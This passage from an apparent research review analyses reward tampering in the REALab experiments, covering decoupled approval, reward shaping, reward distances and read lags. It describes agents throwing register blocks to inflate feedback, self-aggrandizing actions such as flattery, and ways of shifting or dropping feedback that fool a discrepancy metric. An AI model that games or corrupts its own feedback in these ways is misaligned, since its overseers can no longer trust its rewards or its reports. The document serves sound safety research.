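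where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\tilde d$ is the read value. The gradient points in the direction that makes the queried action more likely, so a high reading makes the agent choose that action more often. The proof that additive query-independent corruption drops out of the expected update has four steps.

1. Replace the read value $\tilde d$ with $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
2. Split the expectation into two terms, $\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$.
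3. The next state $s'$ depends on the action but not on the query, and the two are independent draws. The second term is therefore a product, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$.
4. The second factor of this product is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:
$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

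What remains is the update that uncorrupted feedback would have produced.

In the two-action example, suppose the agent chooses each action half the time and the bad action adds 50 to the reading. For a simple policy with one parameter, the gradient is +0.5 when the query is about the good action and −0.5 when it is about the bad one. An ordinary learner reads 1 after the good action and 50 after the bad one, so its average update is (0.5 − 25)/2 = −12.25, which pushes the policy strongly toward the bad action. With decoupling, the extra 50 appears half the time regardless of the query, so readings average 26 for queries about the good action and 25 for queries about the bad one. The average update is then (13 − 12.5)/2 = 0.25, the same as with clean feedback.

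A decoupled agent that bumps into a block can therefore produce a discrepancy of 50 even though it has no incentive to tamper. It also has no incentive to avoid the block unless the supervisor penalizes moving it.

The cancellation holds only on average. If the register adds 50 to both actions, single updates in the example are either +25.5 or −25, compared with +0.5 or 0 for clean feedback. The average is still 0.25, but the spread is about a hundred times as wide, so an equally precise estimate takes about ten thousand times as many samples. Subtracting a running average of the readings removes this extra spread when the offset is constant. Uesato and colleagues report that, in practice, constant corruption adds noise to approval-based algorithms but does not affect their estimates of how actions compare. They also report that an imitation learner gets the wrong action, because it decodes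 the reading as the number of an action to copy.

The proof also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. Uesato and colleagues found that this can restore the tampering incentive in Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action and updates only the one in the query. In their example, approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and taking the bad action adds 10 to the reading. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that training has two equally long phases, and the agent picks the bad action 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. Most queries about the bad action then fall in the first phase, when corruption is common. These queries have an average error of 8.2, compared with 1.8 for queries about the good action, and the difference of 6.4 outweighs the 1 point of approval.

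The cause is *confounding*. Action and query are independent at any one moment, but both depend on a policy that changes over time. The correction mentioned earlier fixes this by dividing the learning rate by the probability of the query. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and each action has an average error of 5. The stored values may still end up too high, but Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between them converge to the differences in approval.

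### Actions that raise their own score

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real-world settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those actions. For example, an assistant's flattery might make its user more inclined to approve of flattery but no more inclined to approve of anything else.

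Suppose the bad action is of this kind and adds $L$ to the reading only if the query is also about the bad action. If the agent takes the bad action with probability $q$, queries about it get an average boost of $qL$. Decoupling therefore multiplies the incentive by $q$ but doesn't remove it, and the expected update favours the bad action once $qL$ exceeds 1. With $L = 20$, the threshold is $q = 5\%$. Training makes the action rarer when $q$ is below the threshold, but when $q$ is above it, the action becomes more common and the boost grows further.

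This fits the paper's suggestion that guarantees might hold under much weaker assumptions, as long as self-aggrandizing actions are sufficiently unlikely at each step. The paper suggests that something similar lets decoupled approval avoid tampering in REALab, where the assumption doesn't hold, but leaves a rigorous investigation to future work. This would offer little reassurance if the agent was likely to take the self-aggrandizing action from the start, or found it through heavy exploration.

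### Constant offsets and the length of an episode

An equal offset on every action can change what an ordinary reward learner learns, because the learner adds up its readings and the total offset grows with their number. Suppose 100 steps remain in the apple-collecting task, where taking the large apple earns 10 and ends the episode, and a displaced block adds 0.5 to every reading. Taking the apple at once gives a total of 10.5, wandering until time runs out without taking it gives 50, and taking it on the last step gives 60.

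An offset of −0.5 has the opposite effect. A small apple is worth 1, so the agent should skip any that takes more than two extra steps to fetch. In both cases the discrepancy changes the best policy, even though it is a twentieth of the threshold.

Reward designers know this problem well. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses at each step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar problem with rewards learned from human preferences, where the data leave a constant undetermined and its value can make finishing desirable or undesirable. The same paper notes that the constant does not affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. The approval learners of Uesato and colleagues act this way, so a constant offset does not affect them even when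 episodes vary in length. A reward learner would also be unaffected if episodes had a fixed length and it kept reading the register after the agent had finished the task.

### Potential-based shaping

Which errors can a learner that plans ahead safely ignore? The standard answer comes from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an added reward never changes the best policy if it has the form

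$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a *potential*, meaning any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They also proved that, conversely, any other added reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the theorem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. If each move toward the goal earns an extra 3 points, moving forward and then back gains 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever instead of reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 per move toward the goal, moving back also loses an extra 3 points, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without shaping.

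The proof rests on a sum that collapses. Over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the returns without and with shaping. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the middle term vanishes in an endless task with discounting and a bounded potential, and the last depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, a result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states as a lemma.

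A faulty register might read 20 too high whenever the agent enters a storeroom and 20 too low whenever it leaves. If there is no discounting and every episode starts and ends outside the storeroom, the errors cancel and the best policy is unchanged, but the metric counts every visit as tampering. If the register instead read only 0.5 too high on entry and correctly on exit, the agent could collect extra reward by repeatedly walking in and out, and the metric would not count any of this as tampering.

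The storeroom error is harmless only to a learner that plans ahead. An approval learner responds to the extra 20 for entering but not to the later loss, so it enters. Whether a stream of discrepancies changes what is learned can therefore depend on the learner.

A constant offset $c$ is also a case of shaping, with $\Phi = c/(\gamma - 1)$ in every state. For $c = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential is −5,000 everywhere. Offsets are harmless in endless tasks but not in tasks the agent can end, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains when an episode stops, and here it depends on how long the episode lasted. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) cites a fix by Grzes that sets the potential of every final state to zero. For the register, this would mean an error of 5,000 on the last reading instead of 50, to make up for the readings the agent gave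 up by finishing, and a knocked block does not produce that larger error.

The theorem is about which policy is best, but a learner still has to find that policy. Suppose a learner starts with estimates of zero for both actions, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and tries the bad action first. An offset of +50 pushes that action's estimate above zero, so the learner may never try the other one. An offset of −50 pushes the estimate below zero, so the learner tries the good action next. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) deliberately uses such shifts.

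The basic guarantee also requires a fixed potential, which a drifting register does not have. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that researchers have extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time, but finds little theory on how changing signals interact with neural networks or with the reuse of stored experience. A learner that reuses old readings might compare one action's score from before a drift with another's from after it. An offset that is equal for all actions at every moment could then favour whichever action the agent tried later.

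### Distances that ignore harmless errors

Some researchers have built these invariances into measures of how far apart two reward functions are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

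The capital letters inside the expectation are states and actions drawn from distributions the experimenter chooses. If a potential raises the first term, the averages fall by the same amount. EPIC computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized functions over a sample of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones.

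In the two-action example, with written values 1 and 0, EPIC gives the right answer for both pairs of readings. The readings 51 and 50 correlate perfectly with the written values, so the distance is 0. The readings 1 and 1.5 have a correlation of −1, so the distance is 1.

The STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) of Skalse and colleagues also ignore changes that depend on where an action happens to lead but average out to zero, whereas EPIC counts them. If a kick is equally likely to make the reading 12 too high or 12 too low, the error exceeds the threshold of 10 every time, but no policy gains by kicking. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong function. EPIC lacks this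 guarantee. On 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, compared with 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same distance formula.

### From reward functions to a stream of readings

Such a distance may be hard to use in place of the raw discrepancy, because it compares functions, which have a value for every possible transition, while a register's log covers only what the agent did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the gap with a ten-by-ten grid. The grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves. EPIC needs averages over the remaining combinations, and missing values can distort them badly. The paper proposes a distance that copes better with sparse samples.

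In a simulator, an experimenter could fill the gaps by setting up any state, writing a value and reading it back. The state would have to include the positions of the blocks, because otherwise the same state would give different readings at different times.

Coverage would remain a problem, because tampering opportunities tend to be where agents rarely go. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. The difference showed up only on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, where the distance was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on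 the true reward. A metric could similarly miss the effect of throwing a block if the agent has not yet learned to throw it.

Episode return correlation, which Gleave and colleagues used as a point of comparison for EPIC, is the measure closest to a register's log. It uses only two totals per episode, here the total written and the total read, and is unaffected by a constant offset if all episodes have the same length. Suppose an agent shoves the base block by 10 at the start of every 100-step episode. Each total read is then about 1,000 higher than the total written, so the correlation is perfect and the distance is zero. The measure would miss tampering that is the same in every episode unless the log also included episodes in which the agent left the block alone.

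Random error could have the opposite effect, making a register look substantially corrupted when its errors are harmless. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance from samples in a simulated robot-arm task and got about 0.9 for two functions whose true distance was 0. They think this happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise counts as positive. The estimates still ranked several functions in the expected order.

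Even an exact distance would describe the room and the register, not the learning algorithm. An ordinary approval learner and a decoupled one in the same room face the same written and read values, so the distance is the same for both. Under the assumption of Uesato and colleagues, however, only the ordinary learner has an incentive to tamper. A reward distance seems more useful before training, as a check on whether an agent that optimizes the readings directly would gain by moving the blocks.

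## Theory of delayed rewards and mismatched read times

Every discrepancy so far has been the difference between a written value and a read value from the same step. But *REALab* compares a value written to the register with the value "observed on a subsequent read", which leaves open how much later the read can come. In the platform's protocol, the physics simulation advances by one tick between the write and the read, but the notation gives both values the same time index, so this tick doesn't count as a delay.

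A value can wait longer than that built-in tick before the learner reads it, and the *read lag*, $\ell$, is the number of extra steps. A single two-block register cannot hold a value for two steps if a new one arrives at every step, because each write moves the offset block. A lag therefore requires several registers that take turns, or a queue between the register and the learner. Research on delayed rewards is about how agents can learn from them, not how to measure tampering, so applying its results to the discrepancy metric is an extrapolation.

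### Pairing reads with writes

Suppose three registers take turns, the read lag is two steps, and nobody touches the blocks. All the registers hold 0 at the start.

| Step | Written value | Read value | Read value minus value written at the same step | Read value minus value written two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
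| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The same-step comparison twice exceeds the threshold of 10, so the episode counts as tampering even though nothing altered any value. Comparing each reading with the value it came from gives a discrepancy of zero every time. The totals also match, with 13 units written and 13 read.

The same-step difference has two parts:

$$\tilde D_t - D_t = (\tilde D_t - D_{t-\ell}) + (D_{t-\ell} - D_t)$$

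The first bracket is the corruption. The second is the change in the written feedback over $\ell$ steps, which does not depend on the state of the register. If the feedback is the same at every step, the lag has no effect. A large isolated reward produces two false differences, one when it enters the register and one when it leaves. Approval scores can vary at every step because the agent keeps asking about different actions. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, about 8% of the same-step differences in an untouched register would exceed 10.

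### Moving feedback from one step to another

Comparing totals would avoid the false signal from the lag, since the lag left the total unchanged. But it would also miss an agent that takes feedback from one step and adds it to another, because the total stays the same then too. Suppose the agent in the same room pushes two offset blocks, moving the one that holds step 2's value from 0 to 12 and the one that holds step 4's value from 12 to 0.

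| Step | Written value | Read value | Read value minus value written at the same step | Read value minus value written two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

The totals are still 13 and 13, and the same-step differences never exceed 1. By either measure, this agent looks at least as good as the one that left the blocks alone. Only the correct pairing reveals the interference. A learner that knows about the lag credits each reading to the action two steps earlier, so it now gives the action at step 2 the 12 units that the action at step 4 earned.

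The harm this does depends on the learner. An approval learner judges each action by its own reading, so it learns to repeat the wrong action. A learner that maximises the plain sum of its readings may not be misled at all. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that moving rewards within an episode leaves the best policies unchanged if every episode keeps its total and the return is undiscounted. For such a learner, the totals are the right thing to compare if the only question is which policy is best.

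With a discount, timing matters again. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reading of 10 that arrives 50 steps from now is worth about 6, so an agent that could make it arrive at once would gain almost 4 units without changing the undiscounted total.

Even without a discount, the learner may not find the best policy. Many algorithms assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action, but a delayed reward can depend on something that happened much earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also proved that temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the next one, can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which mistimed rewards kept a standard algorithm from learning two video games, even though the attack could not alter the reward values.

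### Values that arrive after the end

The totals agreed in the first example partly by luck, because the two values still unread at the end were both 0. If the 12 had entered the register at step 5, the agent would have read only 1 of the 13 units, so the totals would have differed by 12.

*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) defines *spillover* as reward that actions generate within an interval but that arrives after it. In the paper's model, each action generates at most 1 unit of reward, so the spillover is at most the longest delay. Spillover can be small even when delays have no upper limit. For example, if half of each reward arrives at once, a quarter one step later, an eighth after that and so on, the spillover never exceeds 2. For a register with a fixed lag, the unread feedback is at most the lag times the largest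 written value, however long the episode is.

Even a short lag can leave the most important reward unread. In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the large apple ends the episode, so a lag of one step would leave its 10 units unread. The same-step difference would be −10, exactly at the threshold, and whether the episode counted as tampering would depend on jitter in the blocks.

*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) shows how delayed rewards affect learning. Two agents on a grid lost 1 point per step and got 10 points for reaching their targets, which ended the episode. When the rewards were delayed and the algorithm had no special handling for this, it never received the last few rewards, including the 10 points, and performance suffered badly. The agents performed normally again when the algorithm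 kept a record of past actions, waited for the outstanding rewards after the episode, and matched each reward to the action that produced it. A register experiment could similarly keep reading the register after the agent has stopped acting, with the blocks locked in place so the last values aren't disturbed.

### Late delivery, late consequences and late payment

The read lag is a *reward collection delay*, which *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) defines as a delay where the agent receives the reward for a step only some steps later. Liotet distinguishes it from *sparse reward*, where the task itself gives reward late. In chess, for example, individual moves are hard to score, so a designer may give a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of the match, depending on the result.

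A delayed reward does not create a discrepancy if the delay comes before the feedback is written. Only a delay after the write can affect the metric. If the feedback provider writes 0 after every move and 1 after checkmate, an intact register without a lag delivers exactly those values. Liotet notes that sparse reward can also be viewed as an extreme collection delay, with all rewards arriving together at the last step. *REALab* includes an agent whose feedback provider scores the observation and action from the previous step. The written and read values match, so the discrepancy is zero, but a learner that ignored the one-step offset would credit the wrong action.

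An action can also affect the register many steps later. Suppose an agent kicks a support from under a shelf that holds the base blocks. Ten steps later the shelf tips, and from then on every reading is 15 too high. If the kick comes at step 40 of a 100-step episode, the discrepancy first appears at step 50, when the agent may be picking up an apple. In the log, picking up the apple then looks like the cause. If the kick comes at step 95, the episode ends before the shelf tips and the metric shows no discrepancy. An inaction rollout of at least ten steps would reveal the connection to the kick.

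*Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) distinguishes the cash a business receives on a given day from the income that results from that day's prices. A business that takes bookings might change its prices today and learn up to 14 time steps later which of the resulting customers cancel. The cash it receives today includes the effects of older bookings. To judge today's prices, it needs the immediate income plus any later changes to the bookings made today. Similarly, the discrepancy at a given step includes the late effects of earlier actions and leaves out those of the current one.

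Whether the kick reveals a tampering incentive depends on how far ahead the learner looks. A learner that adds up its readings gains 15 units at each of the 51 steps from 50 to 100, or 765 in total. An ordinary approval learner without a read lag gains nothing from the kick, because it credits each reading to the latest action. The shelf tips at step 50 whatever the agent does at that step, so the error is the same for every action and doesn't favour any of them. This fits Uesato and colleagues' results, in which approval agents tampered only when they met a register along the way.

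A read lag can change this. With a lag of 12, the approval score for the kick stays in its register until step 52. By then the shelf has tipped, so the score is 15 too high, and a learner that correctly pairs readings with actions will reinforce the kick. With approval feedback, a longer lag therefore gives an action more time to corrupt its own score. Decoupling should still protect against this, as long as the agent's actions during the wait don't depend on the query.

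### When the learner uses the wrong pairing

The experimenter's log and the learning algorithm can mispair values independently. If the algorithm mispairs them, correcting the log doesn't correct what the agent learns.

Sintes and colleagues analyse this for *action delay*, where a decision made at step $t$ takes effect at step $t+k$. The usual temporal-difference update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

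where $Q$ is the estimated long-term value of an action and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update assumes that $a_t$ led to the reward $r_{t+1}$. With an action delay, the reward comes from the decision made at step $t-k$, but the algorithm credits it to the decision made at $t$. They prove that this $k$-step mismatch has the same effect on the updates as a $k$-step reward delay. The remedy is to store each state and decision for $k$ steps and update the estimate when the matching reward arrives.

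The mismatch could harm an approval learner more seriously than by slowing its training. In the earlier example, approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. Suppose the bad action also adds 0.2 to the reading. The table shows the average readings if the agent picks each action half the time, independently of its earlier choices.

| Pairing | Credit to the good action | Credit to the bad action | Action the agent learns |
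|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.2 | good |
| One step late | 0.5 | 0.7 | bad |

With the wrong pairing, each action gets the approval for the previous one, which averages 0.5 whichever action the agent now takes. The approval therefore cancels out when the actions are compared. The corruption doesn't cancel, because it takes effect at the time of the read, so an error that was too small to matter now determines the outcome. A decoupled learner with the same fault would on average learn nothing, since neither the old approval nor the corruption is related to the current query.

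### Known lags and time stamps

If the lag is constant and known, pairing only requires subtracting $D_{t-\ell}$ instead of $D_t$ and doing the same in the learner. The algorithm needs some memory to store the last $\ell$ states and actions.

Storing actions doesn't fully repair algorithms that must learn from their current policy. Sintes and colleagues point out that a stored action came from an older policy, and they expect the resulting bias to be negligible for small tables of values but serious for neural networks. Using an older policy's actions also affects decoupled approval's proof that constant corruption cancels, because the proof assumes that the query comes from the policy the algorithm is updating.

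Suppose the probability of the good action was 50% when the agent made its query and has risen to 52% by the time the reading arrives. An offset of 50 on every reading then contributes $50 \times (0.50 - 0.52) = -1$ to the average update, compared with 0.24 from the approval itself. The offset therefore pulls the policy back toward its older version. The algorithm can remove this pull by multiplying each update by the query's current probability and dividing by its old one.

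Time stamps help when the lag varies. Liotet describes earlier work on random delays in which researchers gave the agent time stamps so it could restore the order when a newer observation arrived before an older one. A time stamp can likewise be used to match a reading to the write it came from, whatever the lag. Liotet concludes that late rewards slow learning but have little effect on final performance as long as the learner can match them to the right steps.

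The agent must not be able to change the stamp. If another pair of blocks stored the step number, the agent could move them and reassign a reading to a different action without changing the reading's value. An experimenter can protect the metric by keeping a separate copy of the stamps in the simulator's log, but this does not protect the learner.

### Estimated lags

If readings have no timestamps, one can try to estimate the lag. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (Wu, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that allocates bandwidth in a mobile network. On their test network, cutting a user's allocation to zero reduced the download rate only after a delay. They trained a small neural network to predict the next delay from past ones, then used its predictions to assign each reward to an earlier action. This reduced violations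 of the network's latency limits by up to 25% compared with algorithms that ignored the delay.

The method requires the actual past delays, because its predictor is trained on them. It also minimises the mean squared error, which may be a poor target for a register. If the lag is 2 or 3 steps with equal probability, the prediction that minimises this error is 2.5, which is never the actual lag. Rounding it to 2 or 3 gives the wrong pairing half the time, and a one-step error on an isolated value of 12 produces two false differences above the threshold.

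When the delays are unknown, choosing the lag that makes the written and read values agree best can give the wrong lag. In the second table above, the absolute differences add up to 24 at the true lag of two, 26 at a lag of one and only 2 at a lag of zero. The estimate would therefore be zero, and the corrected log would show almost no discrepancy. It seems safer to measure the lag beforehand by sending recognisable values through the registers in a room without an agent.

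### Mixed and overwritten values

With a variable lag, several values can arrive at the same step. If the learner receives only their sum, it may be unable to tell how much each action earned. Liotet calls a delay *anonymous* when the agent doesn't know which step a reward came from. Mondal and Aggarwal give the example of a website that shows a customer several advertisements and later has data only on how much the customer spent on each type of product.

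Their algorithm divides training into long phases and takes the same action in a given state throughout each phase. Late rewards from an earlier phase distort the estimates, but each phase receives only a limited amount of them, so their effect shrinks as data accumulate. The method works when the learner can at least see which state each reward came from. They describe the fully anonymous case as notoriously difficult to analyse.

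A similar idea gives a rough check on a register. Suppose written values lie between 0 and 10, the lag varies but never exceeds two steps, and every value arrives exactly once. Over a window of 100 steps, delays alone can then make the totals written and read differ by at most 20. If an agent shifts a base block by 4 at the start of the window, and all the readings depend on that block, the totals differ by about 400, so the shift is easy to detect without matching individual values. A one-time change of 12 to a single reading could still pass for a delay, and moving feedback from one step to another within the window would not change the totals.

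Overwritten values are even harder to handle. Suppose a single register receives the values 1, 0, 0, 12, 0 and 0, but the learner reads it only at odd-numbered steps. It reads 1, 0 and 0, and each reading matches the latest write. The lost 12 causes no discrepancy because the next write replaces it before the learner reads it. Time stamps would show that the value from step 4 is missing, but the learner still wouldn't receive the 12 units. An agent that could delay the reader by a step whenever a low score was waiting could remove bad feedback in this way, and every completed read would still match its write. Detecting this requires a separate count of values that never reached the learner.

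## Simulation experiments with movable registers

In theory, an ordinary reward learner should seek out loose register blocks, an approval learner should move them only when they are within reach, and a decoupled approval learner should have no incentive to move them. Uesato and colleagues tested these predictions in REALab. Their study is still the main direct test of the discrepancy metric because it put agents with and without an incentive to tamper in the same rooms and measured them all in the same way.

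### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples lie in a large room. The large apple is in a second room behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Since collecting the large apple ends the episode, the best plan is to collect the small apples first, then step on the sensor and fetch the large one.

The table shows the results for six agents. QL stands for Q-learning, PG for policy gradients and DA for decoupled approval.

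| Agent | What it learns from | Episodes that count as tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Rewards read from the register, added up over time | 78% | 1.0 |
| Non-embedded | The same rewards, delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval QL | Approval scores for the action it takes, by Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL | Approval scores for a separately drawn query, by Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
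| Approval PG | Approval scores for the action it takes, by policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | Approval scores for a separately drawn query, by policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

All six agents used neural networks. Most trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps, and the standard agent trained for 24 hours. Uesato and colleagues then froze each network and measured it over 5,000 episodes. The reported results are averages over two *seeds*, or training runs with different random numbers.

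The approval scores came from the non-embedded agent's estimates of how much reward each action would lead to, not from a human. That agent had learned only about apples, so its scores included no penalty for moving a block.

### The standard agent

The standard agent's result is the easiest to interpret. Its tampering rate was thirteen times that of the non-embedded agent, and its true return was worth one small apple. Uesato and colleagues also mention that the scale of its returns was roughly 300 times that of the non-embedded setup. If that factor applies to episode totals, the agent read about 4,400 units of feedback per episode for a true return of one unit. Its tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, far more than for the other agents, but even a rate of 58% would be nearly ten times the non-embedded rate.

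The standard agent was also worse at collecting apples than the non-embedded agent in the 22% of episodes that did not count as tampering. If it had matched the non-embedded agent in those episodes, they alone would have raised its mean return to 3.3. Its mean was 1.0, so it can have averaged at most about 4.5 in them. Perhaps it was moving the blocks in many of these episodes too, but not enough to cross the threshold. It may also have been bad at collecting apples because it had hardly practised.

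### A 6% rate with nothing to gain

The non-embedded agent has no tampering incentive, so every episode in its 6% is a spurious detection.

Another agent helps separate bumps from noise in the physics simulation. It also received its rewards directly, but lost some of them when a separate neural network judged that it was probably tampering. Its rate was 2% and its return was 14.4. An agent cannot make the physics less noisy by behaving differently, so noise probably explains no more than about 2 of the 6 points. The rest seem to come from bumps that a more careful agent can avoid. This split is rough because rates varied by up to 3 points between seeds.

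Two imitation learners that received their feedback directly each had a rate of 8% and a return of 14.0. Agents with no incentive to tamper and no penalty for tampering therefore had rates between 6% and 8% in this room. That range seems a better baseline than 6% alone.

The non-embedded agent is also a better match for the approval agents than an arbitrary baseline. The approval scores came from the non-embedded agent's estimates, so an approval agent that learned them perfectly would take much the same route and bump into much the same things. This reduces the problem of agents passing the blocks at different rates because of their routes.

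### Policy gradients with and without decoupling

Approval PG and DA-PG use the same learning method and approval scores, and differ only in the decoupling. Approval PG corrupted its feedback in 18% of episodes, while DA-PG matched the non-embedded agent's 6%. Their returns differed by only 0.3, and returns varied by up to 1 between seeds, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap in corruption rates. This comparison is the study's clearest evidence that the metric can detect a tampering incentive.

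Task performance also does not help detect tampering in this case. The standard agent's tampering shows up as a collapse in return, but Approval PG tampered three times as often as the baseline and still collected nearly as many apples. Uesato and colleagues describe an approval agent that gathered apples until it came to a register, threw it for a high reading, and then went back to gathering apples. Throwing a block takes little time, so it barely lowers the true return.

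Some of Approval PG's 18% must also be accidental. If accidents occurred in 6% of its episodes, independently of any learned tampering, the tampering would occur in about 13%.

### Does DA-QL's 12% reveal an incentive?

DA-QL had twice the non-embedded agent's rate, although, according to the theory, it has no incentive to tamper. Chance variation between evaluation episodes cannot explain the gap of 6 percentage points, which is about ten times its standard error with 5,000 episodes for each agent.

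Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Uesato and colleagues report that this variation was less than 3 points for agents other than the standard ones. If this means an agent's two seeds were less than 3 points apart, DA-QL's lower seed was above 10.5% and the non-embedded agent's higher seed was below 7.5%. If it means each seed was within 3 points of the agent's average, DA-QL's lower seed and the non-embedded agent's higher seed could both have been close to 9%. Either way, two seeds are too few to predict a third with much confidence. The difference is probably real, but its cause is unclear.

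One possible cause is a remaining incentive. Without the correction for how often the agent asks about each action, the rate in Unlock Door rose from 12% to 19% and the return fell from 11.9 to 10.2. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table of values, because updating the network's estimate for one action also changes its estimates for others. REALab's corruption also breaks the assumption behind the proof.

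In a two-action example where the assumption does hold, the correction worked much better. Each algorithm ran 100 times from random starting estimates. DA-QL preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15, and Approval QL in none. The uncorrected version often learned the right action if its starting estimates already made tampering unlikely.

Clumsiness is another possible cause. DA-QL's return was 2.9 lower than the non-embedded agent's. If this was entirely because it missed the large apple more often, it would have missed the apple in an additional 29% of its episodes. Those episodes would have run until time was up, with more chances to hit a block. If the remaining episodes had the usual rate of 6%, a rate of about 27% in the long ones would produce the overall 12%.

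The same calculation for the other Q-learning agents gives a required rate of about 34% for the uncorrected version and 44% for Approval QL. If long episodes fully explained the excess, the three figures should be similar. Extra time could therefore explain DA-QL's excess, but probably not all of the excess in the other two. The calculation is crude, because the lower returns may also reflect missed small apples.

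The most useful missing comparison is with a Q-learning agent that receives the same approval scores directly, without a register. If its rate was also 12%, DA-QL's excess would be due to clumsiness. If its rate was 6%, feedback from the register would probably be the cause, although noisier learning could also explain the excess. Without this comparison, DA-QL's 12% rate is weak evidence of an incentive.

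### Corruption in every state

Uesato and colleagues also tested the policy-gradient agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments without physics. Each had ten states and four actions, and the corruption was larger in scale than the rewards. An agent succeeded if its true return exceeded 80% of the return of the agent that supplied the approval scores. DA-PG succeeded in every environment, and Approval PG succeeded in 35%.

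The corruption came from a distribution with only positive values, so DA-PG should have had discrepancies throughout training even though it learned the task every time. A metric that counted any discrepancy as tampering would have flagged both agents in all 1,000 environments. The average size of the discrepancy was more informative. Approval PG collected more positive corruption, so on average it read higher scores than DA-PG even though its true approval was lower.

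### Seek-Avoid and a more careful approver

In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. Every agent except the standard one had a very low tampering rate.

| Agent | Episodes that count as tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
| Non-embedded | 1% | 14.1 |
| Approval PG | 1% | 14.4 |
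| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |
| Approval QL | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |

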